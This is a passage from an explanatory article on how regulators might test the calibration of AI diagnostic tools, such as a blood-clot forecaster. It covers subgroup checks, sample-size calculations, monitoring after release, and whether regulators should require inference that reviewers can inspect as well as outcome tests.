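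2. **Use the intended population.** Testers take consecutive emergency patients from hospitals that had no part in developing the tool. The doctors who establish the final diagnosis don't see the tool's answer.
3. **Report subgroups.** Testers compare forecasts with outcomes separately by sex, age, hospital and any other group for which errors could differ.
4. **Check coherence.** They ask separately whether the patient has a clot and whether the patient does not. They also ask about narrower and broader diagnoses, and repeat each question to measure random variation.
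5. **Set problems with known posteriors.** The prompt gives an invented disease with all the relevant figures. Some problems include symptoms that always occur together, which the tool should count only once.
6. **Reorder and reword the evidence.** The same findings appear in a different order or in different words. Testers also add remarks that carry no information, such as a doctor repeating an earlier guess.
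7. **Test decisions.** They vary the stated costs of a missed clot and a needless scan, then compare the tool's recommendations with the thresholds that follow from its probabilities.
8. **Monitor after release.** The hospital keeps comparing forecasts with diagnoses, and a new model version goes through the tests again.

Steps 4 to 6 need no patient outcomes, so a regulator can repeat them with little work for every new version of the tool. The regulator should keep the questions secret, because developers may otherwise train the tool on them. Real cases take longer to collect, but they are the only direct evidence of calibration.

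A regulator would need to check subgroups separately because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the tool gives a 20% probability to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women have clots. The tool is right overall, since 20% of the patients have clots. But a hospital that scans only patients above 25% would scan none of the men, even though their risk is 30%, and would miss the 300 who have clots.

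If the hospital scans only patients whose probability is above 10%, monitoring may never show how many of the others had clots. The hospital needs to follow up a random sample of the patients it didn't scan, or it will have almost no data for checking the tool's low probabilities.

Comparing the total number of predicted cases with the number observed can provide an early warning that a tool is miscalibrated. Suppose the predicted probabilities for 1,000 patients add up to 80 clots, and doctors find 110. If the tool were calibrated and the cases independent, the number of clots would have a standard deviation of no more than about 9. The excess of 30 is more than three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The hospital should then look for a cause, such as a change in its patients or an unannounced update to the model.

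### How many cases a calibration test needs

A regulator who wants to check the tool's 70% forecasts needs enough patients with that forecast to measure how often they have clots. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, the number of independent cases is

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate in a 95% interval. Other forecasts and margins need different numbers:

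| Forecast | Margin | Cases with that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 points | 323 |
| 70% | 2 points | 2,017 |
| 90% | 5 points | 139 |
| 10% | 2 points | 865 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,522 |

These numbers include only patients who receive the forecast in question. If the tool gives a forecast of about 70% to one patient in 50, a study would need about 16,000 patients to find 323 with that forecast. Separate results for four equally common subgroups would require about 65,000 patients.

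The cases also have to be independent. If each patient appears five times and outcomes for the same patient have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of visits rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 580. The same problem arises when many questions are about one document or one election.

Even 323 independent cases measure the frequency only to within 5 points, which gives a good tool little chance of passing a strict test. Suppose the tool passes only if the whole confidence interval lies between 65% and 75%. With 323 cases the interval is about 10 points wide, so the tool passes only if almost exactly 70% of the patients have clots. A perfectly calibrated tool would need about 880 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

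A more lenient rule, which fails a tool only when the interval excludes 70%, lets a developer make failure less likely by testing fewer patients. With 20 patients, the interval is about 40 points wide, so a seriously miscalibrated tool could easily pass. Testing many bands also creates false alarms, because a perfectly calibrated tool has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent bands.

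Regulators can use all the cases at once by fitting the two numbers from Platt scaling, a and b. For a calibrated tool, a should be close to 1 and b close to 0. This requires far fewer patients than checking each band, but it can miss an error confined to one part of the range. A sensible test would also check calibration separately near the threshold where decisions change, which might be 10% for the clot tool.

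For very rare harms, the number of test cases needed becomes impractically large. If nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million.

### Outcomes alone, or inspectable inference as well?

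Some argue that regulators should test only outcomes. A wrong probability harms a patient whatever process produced it, and regulators approve drugs on trial results even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Requiring Bayesian inference could also exclude the better tool, since heuristic updates often outperformed exact Bayesian ones in Chen and colleagues' tests. Evidence about models' internal computation is also still weak, as the mixed results from Gemma and Qwen showed.

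But a regulator can't always check probabilities against outcomes. Nobody can run enough trials to confirm that a guardrail correctly identifies one-in-a-million catastrophes, and nobody can check forecasts about the 2040s in time to approve a model today. In criminal cases the truth is usually unknown, so laboratories have to rely on artificial DNA mixtures that may differ from the sample in court.

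Outcome tests also measure averages, which may not satisfy someone affected by a single decision. A defendant facing a likelihood ratio of 49 million needs to know which assumptions produced it and whether other reasonable assumptions would have given a much smaller number. A rejected borrower may want to correct a false entry in the data. Good calibration across thousands of other people doesn't help with either problem.

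These objections justify requiring inference that reviewers can inspect for some uses, in addition to outcome tests. The case for this is strongest where outcomes are too rare or too slow to collect, or where people have a right to contest the result. In those cases, regulators should require a calculation that others can rerun and a record of its inputs, because reviewers can already check these. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. Finding Bayesian beliefs inside the network with a probe is an even weaker basis for approval, because the network may have started from a bad prior.

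On this view, a regulator could approve the clot tool on outcome tests alone if doctors make the final decision and hospitals can confirm the diagnoses. The DNA software needs both kinds of evidence. Bank guidance already calls for both conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis for conventional models. It doesn't cover generative models, for which conceptual soundness is hardest to establish.
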